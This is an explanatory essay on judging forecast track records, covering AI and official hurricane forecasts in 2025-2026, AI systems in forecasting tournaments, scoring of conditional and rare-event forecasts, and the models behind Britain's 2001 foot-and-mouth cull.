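In 2025, official Atlantic forecasts two days ahead missed by 99 km on average, while the baseline model, CLIPER5, missed by 353 km (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). The official forecasts' skill was therefore 100 × (353 − 99) / 353, or 72%. A perfect forecast would score 100%, and one worse than the baseline would score below zero.

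Forecasts can become more skillful even as their errors grow, if the storms are harder to predict. In 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts of wind speed three days ahead missed by 15.8 knots, compared with an average of 10.9 knots over the previous five years. But the no-skill baseline missed by 31.6 knots, up from 19.2, because the storms' strength was much harder to predict than usual. The official forecasts' skill relative to that baseline therefore rose from 43% to 50%.

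CLIPER5 is an imperfect measure of forecast difficulty. Its errors account for 67% of the year-to-year variation in the official track error one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues think it is suitable for judging a whole season but probably less useful for judging a single storm.

When the center compares models, it counts only the forecasts for which all of them were available. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model had a three-day track error of 123 km, 18% lower than the official error of 151 km on the forecasts that both had made. The official error over the whole season was 158 km, but using that figure would overstate the improvement at 22%, because DeepMind's model had not covered every storm. If a model finishes its run after the official forecast is due, the center scores its previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position, because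 that is all a forecaster could have used.

### DeepMind's model against the official forecast

The table gives average track errors in kilometres for 2025, converted from the nautical miles in the center's report.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 38 | 36 | 33 | 34 |
| 24 | 58 | 49 | 51 | 51 |
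| 48 | 91 | 77 | 76 | 72 |
| 72 | 151 | 123 | 97 | 84 |
| 96 | 211 | 207 | 144 | 105 |
| 120 | 312 | 321 | 207 | 162 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly" outperformed the official Atlantic forecast from 12 to 72 hours. Whether the difference was slight depends on the measure. Three days ahead, the gap in skill looks small, at 77% for the model and 72% for the official forecast, but the model's errors were 18% (28 km) smaller. Its advantage had nearly vanished by the fourth day in the Atlantic, while in the eastern Pacific it was largest on the fourth and fifth days.

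The comparison leaves out the first two Atlantic storms of the season and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because DeepMind's model was not yet available. The Atlantic figure for three days ahead comes from 103 forecasts of at most eleven named storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm will often have similar errors, so the effective sample is smaller than 103. The official forecast's 9 km lead at five days comes from only 59 forecasts and could easily be due to chance.

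DeepMind's model and the official forecast predicted wind speed about equally well in the Atlantic, but the official forecast was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

Forecasters could consult DeepMind's model when preparing the official forecast, so that forecast was not purely human. On average, their Atlantic track forecasts one to three days ahead would have been more accurate if they had copied the model, as one would expect from Zagzebski's track-record argument for preemption. In mid-2025, however, nobody knew that this model would be the best of several new ones.

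Hogsett nevertheless urged the public to rely on the official forecast, which he called "the most skillful and consistent" and better than any individual model. The center's own report contradicts him on the 2025 track forecasts. His statement fits the report's comparison for 2023 to 2025, which did not include DeepMind's model. In that comparison, the best individual model for Atlantic tracks was the conventional European one, whose skill was about 5% below the official forecast's. The official forecast also changed less from one update to the next than did the models the center compared it with.

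The center's forecasters evaluated their own forecasts, which would normally be a reason for caution, but their report includes two results that an agency trying to make itself look good would probably have left out. A new AI model made more accurate forecasts than they did, and they missed their federal target for two-day Atlantic track errors by about 3 km.

### Hurricane Isaias

The clearest disagreement between AI and physics-based models came in October 2026. The following times are in US Central Daylight Time.

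At 4 pm on Tuesday 6 October, a tropical depression with winds of 35 mph formed in the southern Gulf. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026) forecast that it would become a hurricane on Thursday and approach the northern Gulf Coast on Friday. Klos (2026) reported in *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf* that the first official forecast put landfall between New Orleans and Panama City Beach, Florida. The physics-based models favoured a weaker, slower storm hitting Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models favoured a stronger, faster one hitting Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

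Meszaros writes that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Panhandle from the beginning. Accounts from the time are less definite. Lanza (2026), in *Tropical Depression 9 likely to threaten the central or eastern Gulf Coast*, wrote that the model's track that Tuesday headed for the central Gulf Coast. He reported that the model gave the storm about a 90% chance of becoming a hurricane and a 45% chance of becoming a major one (winds of at least 111 mph).

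By 4 am on Wednesday the depression had become Tropical Storm Isaias. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026) predicted rapid strengthening and said the coast would probably need hurricane watches later that day. At 10 am the forecasters moved their track east, but it was still west of DeepMind's, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). It was also west of the track from HCCA, a blend of models weighted by past performance and corrected for known biases. The forecasters issued coastal watches, citing the stronger and faster storms that the more easterly models predicted.

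At 4 pm, Isaias's winds had reached 65 mph and its forecast track was shifting east (Lucey, 2026, *Tropical Storm Isaias continues to strengthen, track shifting east*). By 10 pm the center was issuing warnings, and half an hour later it upgraded Isaias to a hurricane based on an aircraft's wind measurements.

At 4 am on Thursday the models' tracks still differed, with the physics-based models farther west and the AI models farther east. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), the forecaster on duty, Papin, explained that a ridge of high pressure near the Bahamas and a trough over the Gulf Coast would turn the storm north. He kept the official forecast track close to the previous one and relied on DeepMind's model and HCCA, which "have been our best performing track guidance this year".

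Papin could explain why the storm would turn, but he gave no physical reason for preferring the AI models' more easterly track. He cited their record instead. This partly met Lackey's demand that experts be able to answer questions about the conclusions they pass on, because anyone could ask how DeepMind's model had performed that year and check the answer.

The positions in Thursday's forecast imply a landfall near the Alabama-Florida border at about 9:45 pm on Friday. Early on Friday, aircraft found winds above 120 mph (Lowry, 2026, *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast*), stronger than the 110 mph peak that the National Hurricane Center had forecast a day earlier. Isaias then weakened and came ashore near Destin, Florida, at about 8:30 pm with winds of 105 mph (National Hurricane Center, 2026, *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update*). Thursday's track was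 about an hour late and 105 km too far west, slightly worse than the center's average error at that range in 2025.

The physics-based models disagreed with DeepMind's, but by then they had a clearly worse record, so Lange's rule would have favoured the AI. The forecasters moved their track only part of the way towards DeepMind's, and it would probably have been more accurate if they had moved it further.

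The hesitation may have done little harm. By 4 am on Thursday, the hurricane warning ran from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the far side of Panama City, so Destin had at least 40 hours' notice. Under the cost-loss rule, warning a stretch of coast makes sense even when the probability of a hurricane there is fairly low, because needless preparations cost much less than the damage to an unprepared town. The warning could cover the landfalls that the AI models predicted as well as the official one, so nobody had to settle which model was right before telling people in Destin to prepare.

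### One storm and two seasons

HurriLab, a weather technology company, compared the models after the storm. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports its preliminary results. DeepMind's model came first, followed by European and American AI ensembles, with the conventional European and American ensembles far behind. The conventional ensembles' track errors were more than double the five-year average, and they put landfall at least a day too late. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. HurriLab's founder, Hogsett, led the introduction of AI models at the center before leaving, so he has some stake in their success. The center's director, Michael Brennan, agreed that DeepMind's model predicted the track best but told Meszaros that the official forecast predicted the storm's strength better.

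This is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests. Each forecast of Isaias depended on the same ridge and trough, and a model that misjudged them on Tuesday could easily repeat the mistake in every update until Friday. The storm is therefore closer to a single trial than to a dozen. If two models are equally good, each should win about half of all storms, so one win is very weak evidence that a model is better. Ten wins in ten storms would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of a particular model doing that by luck is about 1 in 1,000.

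People also remember the dramatic successes. In mid-September, DeepMind's ensemble showed that a disturbance in the middle of the Atlantic might become the season's first hurricane, while the physics-based models showed much less development (Lowry 2026, *New Area to Watch Over the Middle Atlantic this Week*). No Atlantic hurricane formed until Isaias, three weeks later. That does not prove the ensemble wrong, because it had shown only a possibility, but few people will cite the case as a success for the physics-based models.

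Isaias shows that a learned model can predict a storm's path well when the leading physics-based models get it badly wrong. DeepMind's model evidently did more than reproduce their forecasts.

The season's totals are much better evidence of which model to rely on. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, compiled scores for the Atlantic and for the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that DeepMind's model had beaten every other publicly available model on track, and had beaten the official forecast by as much as 30% five days ahead. On wind speed, it was level with the official forecast, and HCCA was better than both. In Franklin's mid-October update, DeepMind's model was still ahead of the official track forecast in both oceans. These figures are preliminary, but the model had led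 at most ranges for two years in a row.

In a historical study of cyclones in 2023 and 2024, summarised by EconoTimes, DeepMind's model had an average five-day track error of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the conventional European ensemble. Historical tests can cover more storms, but developers may have made choices with those storms in mind, which they could not have done with the storms of 2026.

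### Beyond the tested range

A model's good record on one question may not be evidence of its accuracy on another. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's and better than the conventional European model. But Lowry calls its forecasts of storm strength "absolutely atrocious", with essentially negative skill, meaning that a simple estimate from past storms would have been better. It greatly underestimated how strong storms would become. An official who had seen only its track scores might have trusted its forecast of whether a storm would reach her city as a tropical storm or a major hurricane.

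Physics-based models can have the same weakness. The conventional European model had little or no skill at forecasting wind speed in either ocean in 2025. Forecasters knew this because the center scores track and strength forecasts separately.

In August 2026, the European centre introduced a correction to its AI model. When the developers applied it to the storms of 2025, it cut the model's wind-speed error to a third. New storms will be a harder test, because the developers already knew what had gone wrong in 2025. The correction applies only to the model's single forecast and not yet to its ensembles, which professional forecasters rely on more. Users therefore need to know which version of the model they have, as well as what they are using it to forecast.

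The same is true of DeepMind's model. Lowry told Meszaros that developers update AI models within months or even weeks, while conventional models change once a year at best. Fast updates are a large part of why the AI models have improved so quickly, but they also mean that part of the record comes from a version no longer in use. An update that improves average accuracy could worsen forecasts of some rare kind of storm, and nobody would find out until such a storm came.

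The published track scores measure the error of the ensemble's average path. They don't test its estimates of the probability that a storm will hit a particular place, which an official needs when deciding whether to evacuate a hospital. On 6 October, a 1,000-run version of DeepMind's ensemble had Isaias coming ashore as a major hurricane in 22% of runs, according to Lanza. Isaias did not come ashore as a major hurricane, but one storm is almost no evidence of whether such estimates are well calibrated. The center checks the calibration of its own forecasts of whether a storm will form. In 2025, its two-day Atlantic forecasts were generally well calibrated, but when it gave a 10% to 30% chance of a storm forming within a week, storms formed more often than forecast.

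People who must act on a forecast need it to be steady as well as accurate. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast, but Lowry notes that at first it shifted far more from run to run. A county can't order, cancel and reorder an evacuation in one day. The center's forecasters give up some accuracy for a steadier forecast, which partly explains why they move gradually towards a model they know to be better.

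The most serious limit of AI forecasts concerns storms stronger than any in the training data. A conventional model uses equations of motion that apply to storms of any strength, although it must still approximate what happens inside them. A learned model must extrapolate from weaker storms, and its average score on ordinary storms does not show how well it can do this. Even within the historical record, the most violent hurricanes, which do the most damage, are the rarest.

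Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, came close to this limit. Its winds of about 185 mph (160 knots) tied the Atlantic record for a storm at landfall. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, DeepMind's model was the best model for Melissa's track, matching or slightly beating the official forecast. But the official forecast predicted the storm's strength better than any of the models up to four days ahead. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm, the forecasters predicted that it would reach Jamaica as a Category 4 hurricane. These results are encouraging for DeepMind's track forecasts in extreme storms and a good reason to keep experienced people in charge of strength forecasts, though Melissa, like Isaias, is only one storm.

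### Keeping both kinds of model

Hogsett says that AI and physics-based models make different types of error, which makes them more useful together. If one model puts landfall 60 km too far west and another puts it 40 km too far east, their average is 10 km too far west. If both are too far east by those distances, the average is 50 km off. The benefit of adding a second model therefore depends on how large its errors are and whether they resemble the first model's.

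A blend can still be less accurate than the best model in it. Averaging the AI and physics-based tracks for Isaias would have moved the forecast west, away from Destin. In 2025, TVCA, one of the center's established blends, had larger Atlantic track errors than DeepMind's model at every forecast range. Another blend, HCCA, did better than DeepMind's model at five days, with an average error of 301 km against 321 km. A blend needs to weight each model by its record, and the right weights may vary with the forecast range.

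Disagreement between models is useful even when nobody averages their forecasts. From the split over Isaias, forecasters learned that the landfall was uncertain and which stretches of coast were at risk. A thousand runs of a single AI model cannot replace this, because they all share any errors the model has learned.

If a government retired its physics-based models because of the 2026 track scores, it would save the cost of the supercomputers but lose a second opinion on AI forecasts. It would also lose a source of training data. Developers train AI models on reanalyses, which use physics-based models to fill the gaps between observations, and new AI models will need new reanalyses as the climate changes. Forecasters would also lose a way to investigate why a storm might turn, which they need to judge whether an odd AI forecast is a discovery or a fault.

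Above all, retiring the physics-based models would deprive the government of its main check on the AI in the conditions where the AI has been tested least. The models' average scores understate their value as a check, because nearly all the scored storms are of familiar kinds. Retirement would also be hard to reverse. If the AI later failed in an unprecedented storm, forecasters would have to decide how far to trust an old model that nobody had tested for years.

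## AI forecasts of political and economic events

Hurricane forecasts can be checked within five days, and many times a season. Ministers' questions are often harder to check, such as whether a ceasefire will hold, whether unemployment will rise next year, and how a tax cut would affect it. AI systems now have a public track record on some such questions, and the best systems forecast about as well as the best humans. But that record mostly covers predictions of what will happen in the next few months, while a minister choosing a policy needs to know what would happen under each option.

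### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually score a probability forecast, such as a 70% chance that a government will fall, with the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the government falls, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it survives, the forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe.

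The table shows how to assess the calibration of a set of forecasts. Three invented advisers estimate the chance that unemployment will rise in each of 100 districts, and it rises in 30 of them.

| Adviser | Stated probability | Districts | Districts where unemployment rose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| A | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| A | 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| B | 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
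| C | 2% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| C | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| C | 98% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

A and B are both well calibrated, since their stated probabilities match the shares in every row. (Real records are noisier, and 14 or 18 rises from 20 forecasts at 80% would be unremarkable.) But B gives every district the long-run average, so it can't help a minister with money for 20 districts decide which ones to choose. A's 20 riskiest districts include 16 of the 30 where unemployment rose. Their Brier scores reflect this difference, with 0.134 for A and 0.21 for B. A's skill relative to B, in the sense used for hurricane forecasts, is 36%.

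C sorts the districts exactly as well as A but is overconfident. This worsens its score surprisingly little, to 0.144. It could harm the minister's decisions much more. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 5%, C's forecasts would lead her to skip it in 60 districts where the risk is really 10%. A good average score is therefore only partial evidence that an adviser's probabilities are right near the threshold for a particular decision.

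### The tournaments of 2026

A language model tested on past events may have learned the answers in training, so ForecastBench, the best-known forecasting test, asks only about future events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), written by the test's organisers, describes its two types of question. "Dataset" questions are made by applying templates to published data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices. "Market" questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events, and more often require judgment about events with no close precedent.

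The human benchmark is a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute reported that the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from theirs. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

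In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports scores from about mid-September on ForecastBench's index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. Harford explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that never did. That is equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097, which is much better than guessing but still far from perfect.

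The AI systems have caught up quickly. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

The institute acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024 and the latest AI systems have answered entirely different questions. It adjusts for differences in question difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The human sample was also modest. The first results from ForecastBench (2025) covered 498 questions, only 76 of them market questions.

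The forecasting platform Metaculus gives humans and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, it compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI "bots" on 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. They finished 1.25 points per question behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. A year earlier, they had been 20 points behind. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

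The most recent result is closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. However, the top four individuals were all human, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points. A ministry that polled every system it could buy would probably do worse than one that consulted a few with good records.

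Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an obvious interest in finding fault with these tests, but some of its objections are easy to confirm. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most questions resolved so far have short horizons, and that some models copy the market prices in their prompts. One older model, GPT-4.5, gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants with the market prices they had received. As of 11 August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten those prices, and neither had the superforecasters.

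Copying other forecasts can't easily explain the AI systems' Metaculus results, so their ability to forecast is probably real. But where a busy prediction market exists, an official may learn as much from its price as from an AI system. The systems are most useful for the thousands of questions that have no market, and their scores on market questions are weaker evidence of how accurate they are on those.

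### What would happen if

"Unemployment will fall if you cut this tax" is a *conditional forecast*, which nobody can score unless the government cuts the tax. Even then, people will see what unemployment does next but never what it would have done without the cut.

Even a complete record of past forecasts cannot show whether an adviser was right about options the government never took. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that the usual way of scoring conditional forecasts rewards accuracy only for actions that the decision-maker has some chance of taking. An adviser could therefore exaggerate the harm from an option that the government always rejects without being penalized.

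Even the results of options that governments do choose can be misleading, because officials choose them for reasons that also affect the outcome. Suppose a large factory is about to close in each of 100 regions out of 200. A ministry knows which ones and offers wage subsidies in 90 of them, but in only 10 of the other 100. The subsidy helps in both groups. It lowers the chance of a rise in unemployment from 80% to 60% in the regions with a closing factory, and from 20% to 10% in the others.

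An AI system has data on which regions have subsidies but not on the factories. Of the 100 subsidised regions, unemployment rises in 55 (54 troubled and 1 healthy). Of the 100 without subsidies, it rises in 26 (8 troubled and 18 healthy). The system learns this pattern and forecasts a 55% chance of rising unemployment for subsidised regions and 26% for the rest. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a better Brier score than forecasting the overall average for every region.

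Now a new minister asks what would happen if she ended the subsidies. The risk of rising unemployment in those 100 regions would increase from 55% to 74%, because 90 of them would face an 80% risk and 10 a 20% risk. The system's record, however, seems to imply that the risk would fall to 26%. If she ended the subsidies for that reason, unemployment would rise in 19 more regions, even though the system was right about every group it forecast.

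Better data would solve this case, because a system with data on the factories could compare troubled regions that got the subsidy with troubled regions that didn't, and find that the subsidy helps. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) describes a general version, in which an AI system forecasts many combinations of circumstances and then changes only the policy. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method depends on including whatever drove the officials' choice, which may be a private phone call from the factory's owner. A ministry could instead assign the subsidy by lottery, which would make the two groups of regions comparable on average, but a lottery can't be used for a single national decision such as whether to close the border.

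Unlike a hurricane forecast, a forecast of a political or economic event can change whether the event happens. If an AI system gives an 80% chance of a gas shortage and the government buys enough gas to prevent one, the warning gets a poor Brier score.

Researchers can also test forecasts in simulated worlds, which can be rerun, unlike real events. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused computer games and a disease model, gave 24 language models a written report on each, and asked what would happen next. They then replayed each world about 1,000 times with different random events. The share of replays in which an event occurred was a good estimate of its true probability. They could also replay a world with one thing changed.

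In one test, AI models forecast events in a strategy game about competing civilisations, then updated each forecast after being told one fact about something else that happened later in the game. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but by the wrong amount. None of them beat a baseline that used only the frequency of the event in other games.

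Lee and colleagues asked AI models how many people in a simulated population of 5,000 would catch a disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But in the version without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations based on the same report. A health ministry can check those equations line by line, so it has little reason to prefer an opaque forecast that is less accurate.

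These results probably understate what AI can do, because the researchers mostly used the lowest reasoning settings and a short report leaves out much of what determines how a game goes. Alexander reports that in November 2026 forecasting researchers still thought AI systems were worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and that a test on real-world questions was some months away.

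### Looking for contradictions

An official can catch some errors before the outcome is known. If an AI system gives a 60% chance that a coalition will survive the year and a 50% chance that it will not, at least one answer is wrong. Looking for such contradictions is called a *consistency check*. If the system bet according to these forecasts, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 should the coalition survive, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 should it collapse. A gambler could sell it both tickets for $1.10 and owe exactly $1 whatever happened.

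*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured how badly a set of answers conflicted by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against them. The paper tested eight language models on ten kinds of check, including one for conditional forecasts. If a model gives a 50% chance of a recession, and a 40% chance that the government will fall if there is one, it must give a 20% chance of both.

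The models of 2024 often contradicted themselves. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite, where a failure meant a contradiction at least as large as giving one a 60% chance and the other 50%. Models that contradicted themselves more on the conditional check also tended to forecast worse. The correlation between the size of the contradictions and the Brier score was 0.92, and it was 0.71 on questions generated from news articles.

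Other checks were much less informative. For forecasts of an event and its opposite, the correlation between self-contradiction and forecast error was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where the models that contradicted themselves more were somewhat more accurate. Few models were tested, and better models may be better at both avoiding contradictions and forecasting. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, its answers became more consistent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate.

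An adviser can pass consistency checks and still be inaccurate. One that answers 50% to everything passes several of them, and so does the system in the subsidy example. Half the regions had subsidies, so its 55% and 26% imply an overall chance of 40.5%, which is exactly right, and no contradiction would alert the minister to the missing factories. The checks are still worth running because they take little effort and can expose a bad adviser before the decision is made. The official should ask the related questions in separate sessions, since a model given them together can make its answers match.

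### Rare events and long horizons

Forecasting records for some rare events accumulate too slowly to be useful. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of a banking collapse at 1% and another puts it at 3%, thirty years without a collapse would have a 74% chance under the first figure and a 40% chance under the second. Such a record would therefore barely favour the first figure. The Brier score helps even less, because if the true chance is 1%, stating 3% worsens the average score by only 0.0004. Yet a government that should act when the chance is above 2% would act on the second figure but not the first.

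Researchers can test forecasts of rare events by replaying a simulated world. Lee and colleagues asked 940 questions about events in a city-building game whose true probability was at most 5% and averaged 1.5%. Every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%, though more capable models overestimated less. An official who relied on such forecasts would take many needless precautions.

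She couldn't fix this by marking down every alarming forecast, because the models also underestimate how extreme outcomes can be. Lee and colleagues asked models for figures that outcomes should exceed only 25% of the time. In historical US measles data, outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded those figures 82% of the time. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models made worse forecasts for series that grow ever faster and may suddenly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. Averages over many subjects can hide such weaknesses. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million forecasts and market contracts, whose probabilities generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

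Long-range forecasts take even longer to check. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity over the coming decades. By mid-2025, researchers could score 38 near-term questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject specialists did about equally well on them. These scores are weak evidence about who is right on the long-term questions. Waiting for a longer record would help little with AI systems, because by the time a model had a ten-year record, its developers would have replaced it many times over.

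Forecasters with good general records have not done as well at predicting progress in AI itself. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But he says the same forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, so a minister planning for AI's effects on employment should expect their estimates to be too low.

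## The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

In March 2001, the British government ordered the slaughter of healthy animals on farms next to infected ones, because computer models forecast that foot-and-mouth disease would otherwise spread out of control. Once the cull went ahead, nobody could check what would have happened without it. Vets, virologists and modellers still disagree about whether the cull was necessary.

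### From first case to cull

Foot-and-mouth is a highly contagious viral disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, and countries free of it restrict imports from those that have it. The government confirmed the first case on 20 February. By then at least 57 farms had the virus, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), and another 62 probably caught it before ministers banned the movement of livestock on 23 February. Sheep, which show few signs of illness, had carried it across the country. Vets soon fell behind: in the first five weeks, slaughter on most infected farms came more than 48 hours after the farmer's report, and in Cumbria, the worst-hit county, the ministry stopped patrolling nearby farms.

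On 11 March the agriculture minister said he was "absolutely certain" that the disease was under control. It was out of control "by any reasonable measure", according to the official Lessons to be Learned Inquiry's *Foot and Mouth Disease 2001* (2002). On 13 March his ministry began sending its data to modellers at Imperial College London, Edinburgh and Cambridge. On 21 March modellers warned that cases would keep growing exponentially. Their worst case was about 1,000 new cases a day by mid-May. A week later, as the data and models improved, they cut that figure to about 400.

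Their analyses also showed that a farm within 1.5 km of an infected one had a 17% chance of catching the disease. The Imperial team advised against waiting for signs of illness, because patrols would miss cases. On 23 March the government set targets of slaughtering animals on infected farms within 24 hours of the farmer's report and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours of the case being confirmed. The slaughter on neighbouring farms became known as the contiguous cull.

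The government's science group first met three days later. Alex Donaldson, a member who ran the foot-and-mouth laboratory at Pirbright, recalls in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016) that four modelling teams dominated the group, while he and his colleague Paul Kitching were often "spectators". But a modeller interviewed for *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) thought the government had mostly used the models to support decisions it had already made. For the contiguous cull, the dates fit Donaldson's account better, since the decision came ten days after the modellers first received the data.

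### Six million or ten million

The ministry recorded about 4.2 million animals slaughtered to control the disease. Another 2.3 million died because the movement ban had left them without grazing or a buyer. The total was about 6.5 million, and the common figure of "six million" is rounded from this total or from slightly lower counts.

*Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) puts the deaths at about ten million. The ministry's database left out many newborn lambs and calves because the compensation for a mother included the value of her young. These animals probably explain most of the difference from the ministry's count, but nobody can confirm the higher figure without a count of them.

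Both totals include animals killed outside the contiguous cull, which was the slaughter of livestock on farms neighbouring infected ones. The National Audit Office attributes about 1.2 million of the recorded deaths to that policy. Kahn (2009), in *Modeling disease spread*, attributes nearly six million deaths to it, but her figure covers every kind of slaughter.

### How the models worked

The teams built different models. One of the clearest is the model that Matt Keeling and others developed during the epidemic, which Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, later adapted. It places every livestock farm on a map as a single point, usually the farmhouse, and gives it the cattle and sheep recorded in the farm census of June 2000. At any time a farm is susceptible, incubating the virus, infectious or slaughtered.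 The rate at which infectious farm A infects susceptible farm B is

rate = susceptibility of B × infectiousness of A × distance factor

Susceptibility and infectiousness rise with the number of animals and differ between cattle and sheep. The distance factor shrinks as the farms get further apart, and the modellers estimated it from the ministry's tracing of earlier cases.

For each simulated day, the computer adds up the infection rates for each healthy farm. If three infectious farms contribute 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, the total is 0.035, which gives about a 3.4% chance of infection that day. The computer then draws a random number to decide whether the farm catches the virus. It also removes farms when vets would have slaughtered their animals. Because chance plays a large part, the modellers simulate the epidemic many times with a cull and many times without one.

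In the model, culling livestock on neighbouring farms kills animals that are incubating the virus before they can spread it, and leaves fewer farms nearby for the virus to infect.

Culling neighbouring farms also kills many healthy animals. An infected farm typically had as many as six neighbours. If each had a 17% chance of infection, culling all six would remove about one infected farm and five healthy ones. To save farms overall, catching each infected neighbour early would have to spare about five other farms. It could easily do so in a growing epidemic, where each infection leads to more and more others. But if each infected farm passed the virus to only 0.8 others on average, catching one early would spare 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 and so on, a total of four farms, and the cull would remove more healthy farms than it saved. This simple sum ignores the benefit of leaving fewer farms for the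 virus to spread to, but it shows why the cull's overall effect depends so heavily on whether the epidemic was already shrinking.

The chance of infection on farms culled as a precaution may have been much lower than 17%. Tildesley and colleagues cite later estimates as low as several per cent. At 3%, catching each infected farm early would have had to spare about 32 others.

### Whether the epidemic had already turned

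Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, argue that the movement ban and the slaughter of infected herds had controlled the spread seven days before the contiguous cull began. The ministry's own epidemiologists put the turning point at a similar date. Confirmed cases peaked in the week beginning 29 March, but infections had peaked 11 days earlier. Mansley and colleagues add that blood tests on sheep from a separate cull of flocks within 3 km of infected farms found the virus in only one flock. This is evidence against the fear that sheep were spreading it widely undetected.

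David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the cull had distorted the infection dates. Suppose animals on a farm caught the virus on 25 March and would have shown signs on 30 March. Without the cull, vets would have recorded an infection dated 25 March. If they slaughtered the animals on 28 March as a precaution, they would never have recorded the infection. The cull could therefore make infections appear to fall before it had started.

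King's argument is sound, but how much it explains depends on the delay between infection and detection. With the five-day delay in his example, a cull that began on 27 March would remove infections from the record only back to 22 March, a few days after the ministry's peak. But the ministry's two peaks were 11 days apart, and a delay that long would extend the effect back to 16 March. King's reply therefore weakens the case against the cull but does not disprove it.

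Even if infections had peaked by 23 March, ministers could not have known it then, because most of the latest infections had yet to show. *Parallels, differences and lessons*, a comparison of the epidemic with COVID-19, notes that no measure shows results for at least one incubation period. Ministers had a reasonable case for acting on 23 March, but a weaker one for continuing unchanged through most of April, when newer figures were coming in.

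The table gives the main results from Tildesley and colleagues, who simulated the epidemic with different versions of the contiguous cull. The ranges cover 95% of simulated epidemics.

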